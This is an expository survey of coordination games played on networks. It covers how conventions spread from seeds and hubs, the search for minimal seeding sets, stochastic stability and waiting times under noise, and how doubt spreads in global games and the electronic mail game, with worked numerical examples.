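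In the example, y rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as the middle group joins, and averages 0.5 over that range. If the group's threshold is 0.55, its members lose on average, so the total falls by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and x* is 0.3. If the threshold is 0.4, the total rises by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and x* is 0.7. If all players have the same threshold, the rule picks the risk-dominant action.

Pęski proved that if all players in a network have enough neighbours, and none has vastly more than the others, the network almost certainly has an equilibrium close to the fuzzy convention x*. He also proved that in some networks every equilibrium is close to x*. One of these is a "city", a large grid where players interact with everyone within a certain distance.

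His simulations compare a city with a random network, each with about 60,000 players who have about 120 neighbours on average. The random network has equilibria near both 30 and 70 per cent whether the middle group's threshold is 0.55 or 0.4. In the city, most simulations with a threshold of 0.55 have equilibria only near 30 per cent, and with a threshold of 0.4 essentially all equilibria are near 70 per cent.

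The city's overlapping neighbourhoods explain the difference. Somewhere in a large city, many players who always choose the favoured action live close together by chance. They lead nearby players in the middle group to switch to it, and the change spreads outwards. On a line, a chance group of players who always choose the other action would stop the spread, but on a grid it can go around them.

Pęski calls x* the only robust prediction in the sense that someone who predicts it will be close to some equilibrium of the true network, even if they are mistaken about who interacts with whom. Players won't necessarily reach it. In the random network with a threshold of 0.4, players who start on action 0 end up near 30 per cent, although x* is 0.7.

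A robust outcome has many mismatched links. With independent thresholds and 70 per cent of players on action 1, about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of links are mismatched, and the share is the same when 30 per cent of players are on action 1. These mismatches occur throughout the network, not just at a border, and no player gains by removing them.

Langtry and colleagues make no assumption about how thresholds are distributed, so a player may have a threshold below zero and play action 1 whatever its neighbours do. The seed then consists of players who prefer action 1 and don't have to be forced. As with a forced seed, best responses from action 0 lead to the equilibrium with the fewest players on action 1.

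They also show how unevenly such a network can respond to small changes. In one of their examples, cutting the weight of a link from 2 to 1 leaves the largest equilibrium unchanged, but cutting it further to 0.98 makes three players abandon action 1. Because each player either switches fully or not at all, the effect of a change does not fade with distance, and the only general limit on its size is the number of players.

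### Hubs as seeds

A hub, a player with very many neighbours, is hard to convert but can be an effective seed. At q = 0.18, a hub with 100 neighbours switches only after 18 of them have. But if someone forces the hub to switch, all 100 neighbours gain a neighbour on action 1 at once.

Watts estimates the chance that a forced deviator with k neighbours starts a large cascade as

1 − (1 − S)^k

where S is the share of all players who belong to the connected mass of vulnerable players. If S is 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent for a deviator with five neighbours and 63 per cent for one with 100. Networks with a few large hubs are therefore relatively safe from random deviations but exposed to anyone who can choose which player to force.

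The advantage of targeting hubs depends on how unequal the network is. In a Poisson network near the upper limit, even the best-connected players have only a few times as many neighbours as the average player, so choosing them helps much less. The advantage also depends on whether the hub is forced to keep its new action, since a hub that switches by mistake may soon switch back.

### The smallest seed that converts everyone

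Durand and colleagues look for the smallest set of forced deviators that moves a network from everyone on action 0 to everyone on action 1. In their majority game, where ties are settled at random, an office of nine people who all work with each other needs four forced deviators, because each of the others then faces a tie, with four of their eight colleagues on action 1. In a tree, forcing every player who has only one neighbour always works, but a smaller set may be enough.

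No network needs a seed of more than half its players. We can divide the players into two sides in any way, then keep moving anyone who has more neighbours on their own side than on the other. Each move increases the number of links between the sides, so the process must stop, and everyone then has at least half of their neighbours on the opposite side. If we force all the players on the smaller side to play action 1, all the others will eventually follow.

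Finding the smallest set is much harder. We can test any one set quickly by running the cascade, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 players out of 100. A related problem is to find the seed of a given size that converts the most players. *Influence Maximization for Fixed Heterogeneous Thresholds* (2019) describes the search for influential players as computationally hard, so researchers rely on approximate methods.

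One such method adds seed players one at a time, always choosing the one that converts the most others. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos showed that it does well when thresholds are random, but Durand and colleagues note that the proof fails for fixed thresholds. In the office of nine, the first three forced deviators convert nobody and the fourth converts everyone, so the method has no basis for choosing between players until the fourth step.

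Durand and colleagues instead start with everyone in the seed and remove players at random:

1. Put every player on action 1.
2. Pick a player at random. If fewer of its neighbours are on 1 than on 0, leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, if the player is on 1, change it to 0. If it is on 0, change it back to 1 with a small probability ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep a record of the smallest set of players on action 1 so far.

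The players on action 1 always form a seed that works. Any player who leaves the set still has at least half of its neighbours in it, so it would return to action 1 by itself if the rest were forced to stay.

The occasional returns in step 3 keep the search from getting stuck. Suppose five players stand in a line and the search removes players 2 and 4. It cannot remove any of the other three, because all their neighbours are on action 0, even though one forced deviator is enough on a line. If player 2 returns, the search can remove player 1 and then player 2 again, which leaves players 3 and 5. If player 4 then returns, the search can remove player 5 and then player 4, which leaves only player 3.

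In the long run, the search visits each working set with a probability proportional to ε raised to the power of the set's size, so when ε is small it spends most of its time at the smallest sets. The proof does not establish how long this takes. In simulations with ε = 0.2 and 100 steps per player, the search came close to the best sets that Durand and colleagues could find by checking every possibility or, in larger networks, by running the search much longer.

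They also found that the smallest seed grew in proportion to the number of players, and concluded that random networks are hard to control. But their networks were very dense, with each pair of players linked with probability one half. The first player to switch needs half of its neighbours in the seed. When everyone is linked to about half the population, that condition alone requires a seed of close to a quarter of all players, so these simulations provide little evidence about sparse networks.

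## Repeated errors, random starting points and speed

A seed can also arise by accident if every player occasionally picks the wrong action when revising. Players usually correct such errors at their next revision, but eventually enough errors coincide to start a cascade. The wait depends mainly on how many errors must coincide.

### Two errors or forty

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies this process under uniform matching, where everyone is equally likely to deal with everyone else. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares uniform matching with matching within small sets of neighbours.

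Suppose 100 employees all use the old format and q = 0.4. Everyone revises in every round, and each has a 5 per cent chance of picking the wrong format. If everyone works with everyone else, the new format becomes the better choice once 40 of an employee's 99 colleagues use it. After a round with fewer than 40 errors, everybody's best response is still the old format, so the errors do not accumulate. The office can switch to the new format only after a round with at least 40 errors, and the average is five per round.

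If the same employees work in a ring, two adjacent errors are enough.

| | Everyone works with everyone | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed in one round | 40 | 2, side by side |
| Chance in any round | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 21% |
| Average wait | 1.6 × 10²⁵ rounds | 5 rounds |

A single pair on the ring then takes another 49 rounds to convert the other 98 employees, or fewer if more pairs appear elsewhere. With 200 employees, the fully linked office needs 80 errors at once, which roughly squares the wait. A ring of 200 has more places for a pair to appear, so the chance of this happening in a given round rises to 38 per cent.

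The fully linked office can also return to the old format, but once everyone uses the new one, this takes 61 errors in one round, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Over a long enough period, the office therefore spends about 10²⁷ times as long on the new format as on the old. If errors become rarer, both waits lengthen and the ratio between them grows. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not vanish as the error rate goes to zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob found that only coordination on the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys many later results of this kind using a theorem by Ellison, which compares the number of errors needed to leave a state with the number needed to reach it.

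The long-run prediction is the same for both offices, though only the ring would reach it in a realistic time. Ellison concluded that history largely determines what people play in large populations with uniform matching, but that evolutionary forces may determine it when players have few neighbours.

### Errors that depend on their cost

A fixed error rate makes a costly mistake as likely as a trivial one. Under log-linear choice, which the economist Lawrence Blume applied to games between neighbours in 1993, costlier mistakes are rarer:

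chance of choosing action 1 = exp(β × payoff from 1) / [exp(β × payoff from 1) + exp(β × payoff from 0)]

The number β measures how closely players follow their payoffs. At β = 0 they choose each option with equal probability, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. At β = 1, an employee on the ring with one colleague using each format chooses the new format 73 per cent of the time, because it earns her 3 and the old one earns her 2. If both colleagues use the old format, she chooses the new one 1.8 per cent of the time, because it earns her nothing and the old one earns her 4.

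If players revise one at a time in random order, the long-run distribution has a simple form:

long-run probability of a state ∝ exp(β × potential)

To see why, we can compare two states that differ only in one player's action. When that player revises, the chance of moving from the first state to the second, divided by the chance of moving back, is exp(β × the change in the player's payoff). The potential function changes by the same amount. With the probabilities above, moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent for every such pair of states, so the distribution stays the same. Physicists know this process as the Ising model of magnetism.

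In the ring of eight, the potential is 16 when everyone uses the old format and 24 when everyone uses the new one. At β = 1, everyone using the new format is therefore e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as everyone using the old one.

The potential can be higher for an action that pays everyone less. Each matched link adds the amount a player would lose by failing to match, which in the stag hunt is 3 on hare and 1 on stag. On a ring of eight, the potential is 24 if everyone hunts hare and 8 if everyone hunts stag, so at β = 1 the all-hare state is about nine million times as likely as the all-stag state. Yet each player earns 6 when everyone hunts hare and 8 when everyone hunts stag. How easily a group leaves stag depends on how much a player loses by leaving while its neighbours stay, which here is 1 per link, and not directly on the payoff from hunting stag together.

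If players have different thresholds, the state with the highest potential may be a mixture of actions. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, show that a computer can still find this state efficiently by treating the problem as one of splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. They also prove that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist.

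### Groups that can switch on their own

A state can dominate in the long run and still take very long to reach, because the potential usually has to fall before it can rise. When noise is low, the wait grows roughly as exp(β × the depth of the fall). On a ring of any length, the first error lowers the potential by 4, and it rises each time a neighbour of someone who has already switched to the new format also switches.

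In 1998, the economist H. Peyton Young gave a general condition for avoiding long waits, based on groups he called close-knit. The condition uses two counts for each subset of a group's members. The first is the number of links that have at least one end in the subset and both ends in the group. The second is the total number of neighbours that the subset's members have, with a neighbour counted once for each member it is linked to. The group is close-knit enough for a given q if the first count divided by the second exceeds q for every subset. No part of such a group can return to action 0 without lowering the potential, even if every outsider plays 0.

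A team of four who all work together, one of whom has a single outside colleague, has 6 internal links, and its members' neighbour counts add up to 13. The ratio for the whole team is 6/13, or 0.46, and higher for every smaller subset, so the team qualifies at q = 0.4. On the ring, a run of six players has a ratio of 5/12 and just qualifies. Two adjacent players do not qualify because another pair of errors could undo their switch, even though neither would go back alone.

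When noise is low, a close-knit group spends most of its time on action 1, and outsiders who switch to action 1 only make this more likely. The time the group takes to switch depends on its own size, not the network's. So if every player belongs to a close-knit group below some fixed size, most of the network switches within a time that does not grow with the number of players. Each group can start switching on its own, without waiting for a cascade from a single starting point. In *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, Young describes norms as typically changing slowly and fitfully at first, then much faster.

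### Networks where the wait explodes

Sparse random networks have few groups of this kind. If everyone has three neighbours, a small compact group of k players is usually a tree with k − 1 links, so its ratio is below one third. No such group can reliably keep the new format at q = 0.4.

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, analyse how this affects the waiting time under log-linear choice. They measure how long it takes to get from the worst possible state to everyone playing the risk-dominant action, as the noise becomes very small.

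On a network where links join only players who live near each other, the potential never has to fall by more than a fixed amount. On the square grid without diagonals, with the office payoffs, switching an L-by-L block of players to the new format changes the potential by 2L² − 10L. The first term comes from the block's area and the second from its border. The change is positive once L is above five, and players can build the block by switching one at a time without the potential ever falling by more than 16, however large the grid is.

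Random networks have no small groups with short borders. Suppose everyone has k neighbours and every group of up to half the players has at least c outward links per member. In normalised payoffs, after s players have switched from an all-old start, the potential is below its starting value by at least

s × [c/2 − (½ − q) × k]

If q is close enough to one half, the bracket is positive. The population must pass through a state in which half the players have switched, so the potential must fall by an amount proportional to the number of players. The waiting time therefore grows exponentially with the number of players. Montanari and Saberi prove the same result for networks in which newcomers link preferentially to well-connected players, provided each newcomer brings at least two links.

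They also consider grids with extra long-range links. If the chance of a link falls only slowly with distance, the long-range links behave like a random network and the wait is again exponential. If it falls faster, most of the extra links are fairly local and the barrier they could prove is far lower. By contrast, long-range links and hubs help a disease spread. A longer version of the work, *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008), shows that the slowest part of a network determines how long the whole network takes.

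### Enough noise makes every network fast

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that, for some combinations of noise and payoffs, a new action quickly reaches a majority on every finite network without isolated players.

The initial error rate, which measures noise, is the chance that a player tries the new action when no neighbour uses it. The payoff gain is a percentage of what players earn by matching on the old action. With an error rate of at least 5 per cent and a gain above 83 per cent, the expected wait has an upper limit that does not depend on the network's size or shape. If the gain is 150 per cent, that limit is below 80 revisions per player. In the office example, an 83 per cent gain means a payoff of 3.66 for matching on the new format, and a 150 per cent gain means a payoff of 5.

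The proof compares the share of people who use the new format with the share who would choose it if they revised their choice. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent and one fifth of each employee's colleagues use the new format. At the original payoff of 3, an employee who revises chooses it 18.7 per cent of the time, so use tends to fall. At a payoff of 4, she chooses it 23.5 per cent of the time, so use tends to rise. Some employees may see very different shares from others. Kreindler and Young therefore find the least favourable way to distribute the users among people's neighbours, and show that above the 83 per cent line, use still tends to rise from every state in which users are a minority. They weight users by their number of neighbours. This steady upward tendency gives a limit on the waiting time.

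At the original payoff there is no such guarantee. In a very large office where everyone works with everyone, use of the new format would rise to just under 10 per cent and then hover there, because above that level fewer people choose it than already use it.

Kreindler and Young consider a communication technology twice as good as the old one. If people review their choice once a week and initially choose the best response nine times out of ten, the new technology becomes widely used in less than seven months on any network. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) extends this kind of time limit to one-way links and to several competing innovations.

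### Why the results on speed differ

Montanari and Saberi let the noise vanish, and their exponential waits on random networks arise only when one action is slightly better than the other, with q close to one half. Kreindler and Young keep the noise at a fixed level, and their result requires a large payoff gain, which at an error rate of 5 per cent means a q below about 0.35. Both results can be true of the same random network, where a slightly better format may never spread but a much better one spreads within months if people experiment enough.

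The two models also treat well-connected players differently. Montanari and Saberi add up payoffs over links, so an employee with 100 colleagues loses far more from a mistake than an employee with two, and almost never makes one. In Kreindler and Young's model, the error rate depends only on the share of neighbours using each action. They defend this by treating errors as temporary shocks that affect all of a player's interactions in a period equally. Hubs therefore hold back change much more in the first model than in the second. The models also differ in how many players must switch before the change counts as complete, but this matters less, because most of the first model's findings of slow change still hold if only, say, 90 per cent of players have to switch.

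*The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) finds that local interaction is slower than uniform matching, which appears to conflict with Ellison's result. Its players make no errors and start in a state from which the risk-dominant action is bound to win. Under uniform matching, this means that more than a share q already play it, so every player chooses it at their first revision, and a million players finish after about 14 average revision intervals. On a grid, the action has to spread outwards, which takes time proportional to the distance, or hundreds of intervals for a million players. Ellison's players all start on the other action, and under uniform matching they spend nearly all their time waiting for the errors that start the change. Local interaction shortens that wait, although the change then spreads more slowly.

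### Random starting actions

The model does not need errors if players start on a random mixture of actions. Under uniform matching, a large population without errors moves to action 1 if the share starting on action 1 is above q, and to action 0 if it is below. At q = 0.4, if 10 per cent of players start on the new format, everyone ends up on the old one.

On a square grid without diagonals, the same start can have the opposite result. Lee and Valentinyi (2000), in *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation*, proved that if each player has any positive chance of starting on the risk-dominant action, a sufficiently large population almost surely ends up coordinated on it. This is consistent with the grid's contagion threshold of 1/4, which means that no finite seed can convert an infinite grid at q = 0.4, because that threshold applies when everyone outside the seed starts on the old format. A random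 start scatters users of the new format across the whole grid.

At q = 0.4, the new format is a player's best choice on the grid only if at least two of its four neighbours use it. A lone user switches back to the old format when it revises, unless two of its neighbours have adopted the new one first. A two-by-two square or larger rectangle of users keeps the new format but cannot grow by itself.

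Suppose a two-by-two square lies directly against a side of a larger rectangle. The player next to the square, in the row that borders the rectangle, has one neighbour in each and switches. The next player along then has one neighbour in the rectangle and one who has just switched, so they switch too, and the whole row fills up. The rectangle is now longer in one direction and can grow again in the same way. The longer a side becomes, the more likely it is that a square lies somewhere against it, so a large enough rectangle will probably never stop growing. Any given small rectangle has only a tiny chance of reaching that size, but a large enough grid contains one that does.

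Blume had shown that an error-free process on this grid can also stop with several rectangles of new-format users, as long as they are far enough apart. Such final states still exist on large grids, but Lee and Valentinyi's theorem means that random starts almost never lead to them.

A "sufficiently large" grid may have to be very large. With a starting share of 10 per cent, only one two-by-two square in 10,000 consists entirely of users, so a side must be about 7,000 players long to have an even chance of such a square lying against it. Other arrangements of users can also help, so this overstates the size required, but a grid of a few hundred players may well stay mostly on the old format.

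With wider neighbourhoods, spread no longer depends on luck along the border. In Blume's calculations for a grid on which players interact within a radius of five, an initial disc of 636 users takes over an area of any size if q is below 0.42. Under uniform matching, a population of a million would need about 420,000 initial users.

### Do long-run predictions matter?

A prediction about the long run is useless for any real office if the long run takes 10²⁵ rounds to arrive. This objection holds for large populations with uniform matching and low noise, as Ellison's comparison shows. It is weaker on rings, grids and networks of close-knit groups, where waits are short, and also where noise and payoff gains are both high. On a large random network where one action is only slightly better and errors are rare, history still predicts behaviour better than the long-run result does.

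Even where the process is quick, it never settles permanently. Blume points out that while errors continue, the population will return infinitely often to states in which most players use the other action. The risk-dominant action prevails only in the sense that the population spends a small share of its time in those states.

In 1996 James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised the more basic objection that the selected action depends on how errors are modelled. If the error rate can differ from state to state, suitable rates can make a population of a given size favour any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player would lose by deviating. Suppose the 100 fully linked employees err 5 per cent of the time while most of them use the old format, but 20 per cent of the time while most use the new one, perhaps because they know it less well. The 61 errors that restore the old format then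 become millions of times likelier than the 40 that remove it, and the office spends nearly all its time on the old format, even though it is worse and risk-dominated.

Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi answer this objection for local interaction in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*. They prove that, for any pattern of error rates, only the risk-dominant action survives in the long run if the population is large enough. On a ring, two adjacent errors start the move to the new format however many players there are, but a return to the old one takes errors all round the ring. The number of errors needed to return grows with the ring's length, so a large enough population outweighs any fixed difference in error rates. Kreindler and Young likewise show that their results on speed hold without the log-linear formula, including for normally distributed payoff shocks and many other kinds of noise.

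People may make fewer errors as they gain experience. *On the convergence of evolution processes with time-varying mutations and local interaction* (2016) proves that, with either uniform or local matching, the risk-dominant equilibrium emerges in the long run if and only if the error rate does not fall to zero too fast. If it falls too fast, a population can stay on its starting convention, even with local interaction, because people stop making errors before enough of those errors coincide.

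## When the expectation of a mismatch is enough

The cascades described so far begin when a player actually deviates and others respond to what they see. But players often have to choose before they know what their neighbours have chosen. Because payoffs add up link by link, the switching threshold then applies to the expected share of neighbours on action 1, so a player may switch even if no neighbour has.

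In the line of four employees, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan all use the old format, and each must decide tonight which format to use tomorrow. Ana has no plans to change.

1. If Ben had heard a rumour that Ana was moving to the new format, and thought it 90 per cent likely to be true, he would switch. The new format would earn him 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 on average, and the old one 2 × 0.1 from Ana plus 2 from Carla, or 2.2.
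2. Ben has heard no such rumour, but Carla thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that he has heard it and believes it. She expects 2.55 from the new format and 2.3 from the old one, so she switches.
3. Dan knows that Ben has heard nothing. But he thinks it is an even bet that Carla is wrong about Ben. He works only with her, so he expects 1.5 from the new format and 1 from the old one, and he switches too.

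The next morning Carla and Dan are using the new format, although Ana never meant to switch and Ben never thought she would. Ben now has a real mismatch with Carla, so he gains by switching. Once he does, Ana gains by switching too.

### Doubt without mistakes

Carla was wrong about Ben, but doubt can also spread when nobody holds a mistaken belief, as in an example by Morris. Two investors, whom we can call Rosa and Carl, play the earlier investment game, in which each gets 1 if both invest and a lone investor loses 2. Investing therefore makes sense only for someone at least two-thirds sure that the other will invest.

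Conditions are occasionally bad for Rosa, in which case she would lose 2 whatever Carl did. She sees a number from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and 0 means that conditions are bad. Carl sees either the same number or the one below it, with equal probability. (If Rosa's number is 0, the one below is 9.)

Suppose Rosa sees 3. Conditions are good, and Carl, who sees 3 or 2, can tell that they are good. Yet neither of them invests:

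- Rosa would not invest at 0.
- If Carl sees 0, Rosa has 0 or 1, with equal probability. Even if she invests at 1, he can expect only ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ from investing, so he stays out.
- If Rosa sees 1, Carl has 1 or 0. He stays out at 0, so she faces the same −½ and stays out.
- The same step then applies to Carl at 1, Rosa at 2, Carl at 2 and Rosa at 3.

The chain continues through all the numbers. With 1,000 numbers instead of ten, conditions would be bad only one time in 1,000, and the two would still never invest.

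### States of knowledge as players

Morris shows that this is a game on a ring. If only player 1 in a ring of 20 has bad conditions, player 2 would gain at most 1 with one neighbour and lose 2 with player 1, so player 2 stays out. Player 3 then has a neighbour who stays out, so player 3 stays out too, and so on round the ring. The odd-numbered players correspond to Rosa seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the even-numbered players to Carl. Rosa's two neighbours are the two numbers Carl might have seen.

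The correspondence is general.

| Game on a network | Game with incomplete information |
|---|---|
| A player | One possible state of knowledge of one person |
| A link | Two states of knowledge that can occur together |
| Share of neighbours | Probability |
| Seed of forced deviators | States of knowledge in which one action is best whatever others do |
| p-cohesive group | States of knowledge in which each person is at least p sure that the other is in the group too |

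Probabilities must add up to one, so an infinite network whose links all count equally has no exact counterpart. Links must also connect one person's state of knowledge to another person's, though Morris argues that this restriction rarely matters.

The last row of the table connects cohesion with common p-belief, which the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. Just as a cohesive group can keep its convention whatever outsiders do, people can keep investing if it is common p-belief that conditions are good and p is high enough. On the ring, no group that leaves out player 1 is more than 1/2-cohesive, but a group must be at least 2/3-cohesive to keep investing whatever outsiders do.

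Rosa and Carl could do better with less information, because knowing the exact numbers let doubt spread step by step from one number to the next. Suppose each learns only whether their own number is at least 5. When Rosa's is, Carl's is too with probability 9/10, and vice versa. These two states of knowledge form a 9/10-cohesive group, so both can invest whenever they hear "5 or more", for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

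### The electronic mail game

The best-known chain of this kind is the electronic mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) uses a version with the payoffs of the investment game. Two generals each decide whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Against a weak enemy, each gets 1 if both attack, and a lone attacker loses 2. A general who attacks a strong enemy always loses 2. A general who does not attack always gets 0.

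Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, his computer sends a message to the second general's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message is lost. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, the computers send 100 messages on average. Each general sees only how many messages his own computer has sent.

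If the first general's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong and he does not attack. If the second general's computer has sent nothing, he is 99 per cent sure that the enemy is strong, and he does not attack either. If the first computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, the second general will not attack, so the first general can expect at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, from attacking. The second general reasons the same way after sending one reply, and so on. They never attack, however many messages get through.

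In Morris's terms, the states of knowledge form a line, and the seed at one end is the general who knows that the enemy is strong. As on any line, the payoffs decide whether the seed's action spreads. If a lone attacker lost only 0.5, the first general could expect about 0.25 from attacking after one unanswered message, provided the second general attacks whenever he has heard that the enemy is weak, so the doubt would spread no further. It spreads along the whole line only if the loss from attacking alone is greater than the gain from attacking together, with that gain reduced slightly to allow for lost messages.

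### A little noise about the payoffs

In global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, doubt arises because each player sees the payoffs with a little private noise, so no mail system is needed. Steiner and Stewart (2008) give a simple two-player example in *Contagion through learning*. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays nothing. If θ is above 1, investing is best whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is always best. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both players know it exactly, they can settle on either both investing or both staying out.

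Suppose each player's reading of θ may be off by up to 0.01. A player who reads exactly 0 thinks there is an even chance that the other has a lower reading and will stay out. This player expects to earn −½ at best from investing, so stays out, and so does a player with a slightly higher reading. The same reasoning then extends to still higher readings. A player who reads exactly 1 thinks there is an even chance that the other has a higher reading and will invest. This player expects to earn at least +½ from investing, so invests, and the same reasoning extends to lower readings.

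The two chains meet at θ = ½, where a player is indifferent if the other has an even chance of investing. The switching threshold for investing in this game is 1 − θ, so players invest when 1 − θ is below ½, which is when investing is risk-dominant. At θ = 0.4, neither player invests, even though both are practically certain that they could earn 0.4 each by investing together.

### Players who switch together

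Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, study a global game on a network. In its simplest form, a player who adopts a technology gets a payoff of θ plus 1 for every neighbour who adopts, and a player who doesn't adopt gets 0. Players with many neighbours are easier to persuade because the payoff depends on the number of neighbours who adopt, not the share. Each player sees θ with a little noise and adopts if the value they see is above some cutoff. Leister, Zenou and Zhou ask which players have the same cutoff.

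Leister and colleagues show that when two neighbours each have a reading exactly at their own cutoff, the probabilities they assign to each other's adopting sum to one as the noise vanishes. If one has a lower cutoff, that player expects the other not to adopt, while the other is certain that the first will. Each link therefore provides exactly one unit of expected support, divided between the two neighbours.

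This lets us find the cutoffs by counting links. As θ rises, the group with the most internal links per member adopts first. The next to adopt is the group of remaining players with the most links per member, counting both links within the group and links to earlier adopters. We repeat this until every player is in a group.

| Network | Who switches together | Links per member | They adopt once θ reaches |
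|---|---|---|---|
| Star with a centre and three outer players | All four | 3/4 | −0.75 |
| Four players all linked to each other, each with one outer neighbour | The inner four | 6/4 | −1.5 |
| | The outer four | 4/4 | −1 |

In the star, all four players switch at the same point, even though the centre has three neighbours and the others have one each. At the cutoff, each outer player thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the centre adopts, while the centre thinks there is a 1/4 chance that each outer player does. Every player's expected number of adopting neighbours is therefore 3/4. At θ = −0.8, nobody adopts, although if all four did, each outer player would gain 0.2 and the centre would gain 2.2.

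Links to early adopters can matter more than having many links. In another of the paper's examples, three players with two links among themselves and three to the earliest adopters score 5/3. They adopt before a second group of three, who are all linked to each other but have only one link to the earliest adopters and score 4/3.

A whole network switches together if no group has more links per member than the network as a whole. This condition holds for every tree and for every network in which all players have the same number of neighbours. If support instead depends on the share of neighbours who adopt, as in the standard model of earlier sections, everyone switches together on any network, provided they value the technology equally.

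A small change in one player's payoff shifts the cutoffs of everyone in that player's set equally and leaves other players' cutoffs unchanged. If adopting becomes worth 0.04 more to one player in the star, every player's cutoff falls by 0.01. In the second network, the same change for an inner player lowers the cutoffs of the inner four by 0.01. The outer four keep the same cutoffs because they were already certain that their inner neighbours would adopt first. In a cascade set off by a forced deviator, by contrast, one more switch can cause the whole network to switch.

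Leister and colleagues also show that the surviving outcome is the one with the highest potential, which log-linear choice also favours in the long run. But they acknowledge a common criticism of global games, from Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz, that other kinds of small doubts about what people believe can lead to other equilibria. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that people's doubts come from this kind of noise.

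### When everyone knows the facts

In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) find that whether people can remove such doubts by sharing what they know depends on the shape of the network. In their model, conditions are either good or bad, with equal probability. A player who takes the risky action gains α if conditions are good and all of the player's neighbours take it too, and loses β otherwise. The safe action yields zero. A player should take the risk only if the probability of success is at least q = β/(α + β).

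Each player receives one signal about conditions, which is right with probability p, and also sees the signals of everyone within r steps. As r grows, everybody becomes almost certain of the truth. But to take the risk, a player must also be confident about its neighbours, who must be confident about theirs. *Local Global Games* defines this requirement in stages:

1. A player has first-order belief if it is at least q sure that conditions are good.
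2. It has second-order belief if it is at least q sure that conditions are good and that all its neighbours have first-order belief.
3. Each later order requires the same confidence that all neighbours have belief of the order before.

A player who meets the requirement at every order has network q-belief. Anyone who has it believes with probability at least q that conditions are good and that every neighbour has it too, so it sustains itself as a cohesive group does. It is weaker than common q-belief because players need to be sure only about their neighbours. It is an equilibrium for players to take the risk exactly when they have network q-belief, and players don't take the risk more often in any other equilibrium.

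On an endless line, sharing signals can fail completely. Let p be 0.7, α be 1 and β be 3, so that q is 0.75, and let everyone see the signals within 100 steps. Each player sees 201 signals, and its neighbour on the right sees one that it doesn't. Suppose all 201 of a player's signals are bad, so it plays safe. The player to its left sees all but one of those signals. Even if conditions are good, the unseen signal is bad with probability 0.3, so this player can be at most 70 per cent sure that its neighbour will take the risk. That is below the 75 per cent it needs, so it plays safe as well.

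The same step works for the next player to the left, whatever new signal that player sees. After 201 steps the chain reaches a player who may have seen 201 good signals and still plays safe. For all this player knows, somebody 201 steps away might have seen the bad signals, and that possibility is enough even if nobody did.

Rospuskova and colleagues prove that nobody ever takes the risk if the network contains a long enough path on which each player sees at most m signals that the previous player does not, and if q is above 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.7, this limit is 0.7 for m = 1, 0.91 for m = 2 and 0.973 for m = 3, so as m grows, the result soon applies only to very risky actions.

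A single path of this kind is enough to stop everybody, so if we attach one endless line to a grid, nobody on the grid takes the risk either. This result depends heavily on the payoffs, which let one cautious neighbour spoil the risky action. If payoffs instead added up link by link, a player on the grid who knew that conditions were good could put up with one cautious neighbour out of four whenever q was at most three quarters.

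A square grid by itself allows players to coordinate. With r = 100, a neighbour sees 201 signals that the player cannot see, instead of one. If conditions are good, about 141 of these signals will be good, and there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that fewer than half will be. The player can therefore predict their total very well without being able to predict any one of them.

A simple rule, such as taking the risk if 60 per cent of all visible signals are good, would still fail, because a player might only just reach 60 per cent with most of the good signals on the side that a neighbour cannot see. The proof therefore requires enough good signals in every large region where several players' views could overlap. As r grows, this requirement becomes almost certain to be met in good conditions, and players who see that it is met can be confident that their neighbours do too. For any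 q below one, players take the risk in good conditions with probability close to one once r is large enough.

In the model of Hutchcroft and colleagues, neighbours only have to agree on one of two equally good actions, and the line does better than the grid. The line has few links between one community and the next, which helps in that model. In the newer model, players on a line are at a disadvantage because their information differs so little from their neighbours'. No full list of the networks on which learning works is known.

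### Players who reason only a few steps

Anyone would find it hard to follow a chain of 201 steps of reasoning. Strzalecki studies what happens in the electronic mail game if people stop reasoning earlier. A general at level 0 does not reason and, in Strzalecki's main case, always attacks. A general at level k takes k steps of reasoning and believes that the other general is at some lower level.

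Among such players, doubt prevents an attack only for the first few messages. A first general at level 4 attacks once his computer has sent three messages, if not sooner. If each player expects the other to be exactly one level below, the number of messages required keeps rising with the level. But if players expect a mixture of levels, a fixed number of messages can be enough for everybody to attack, whatever their level.

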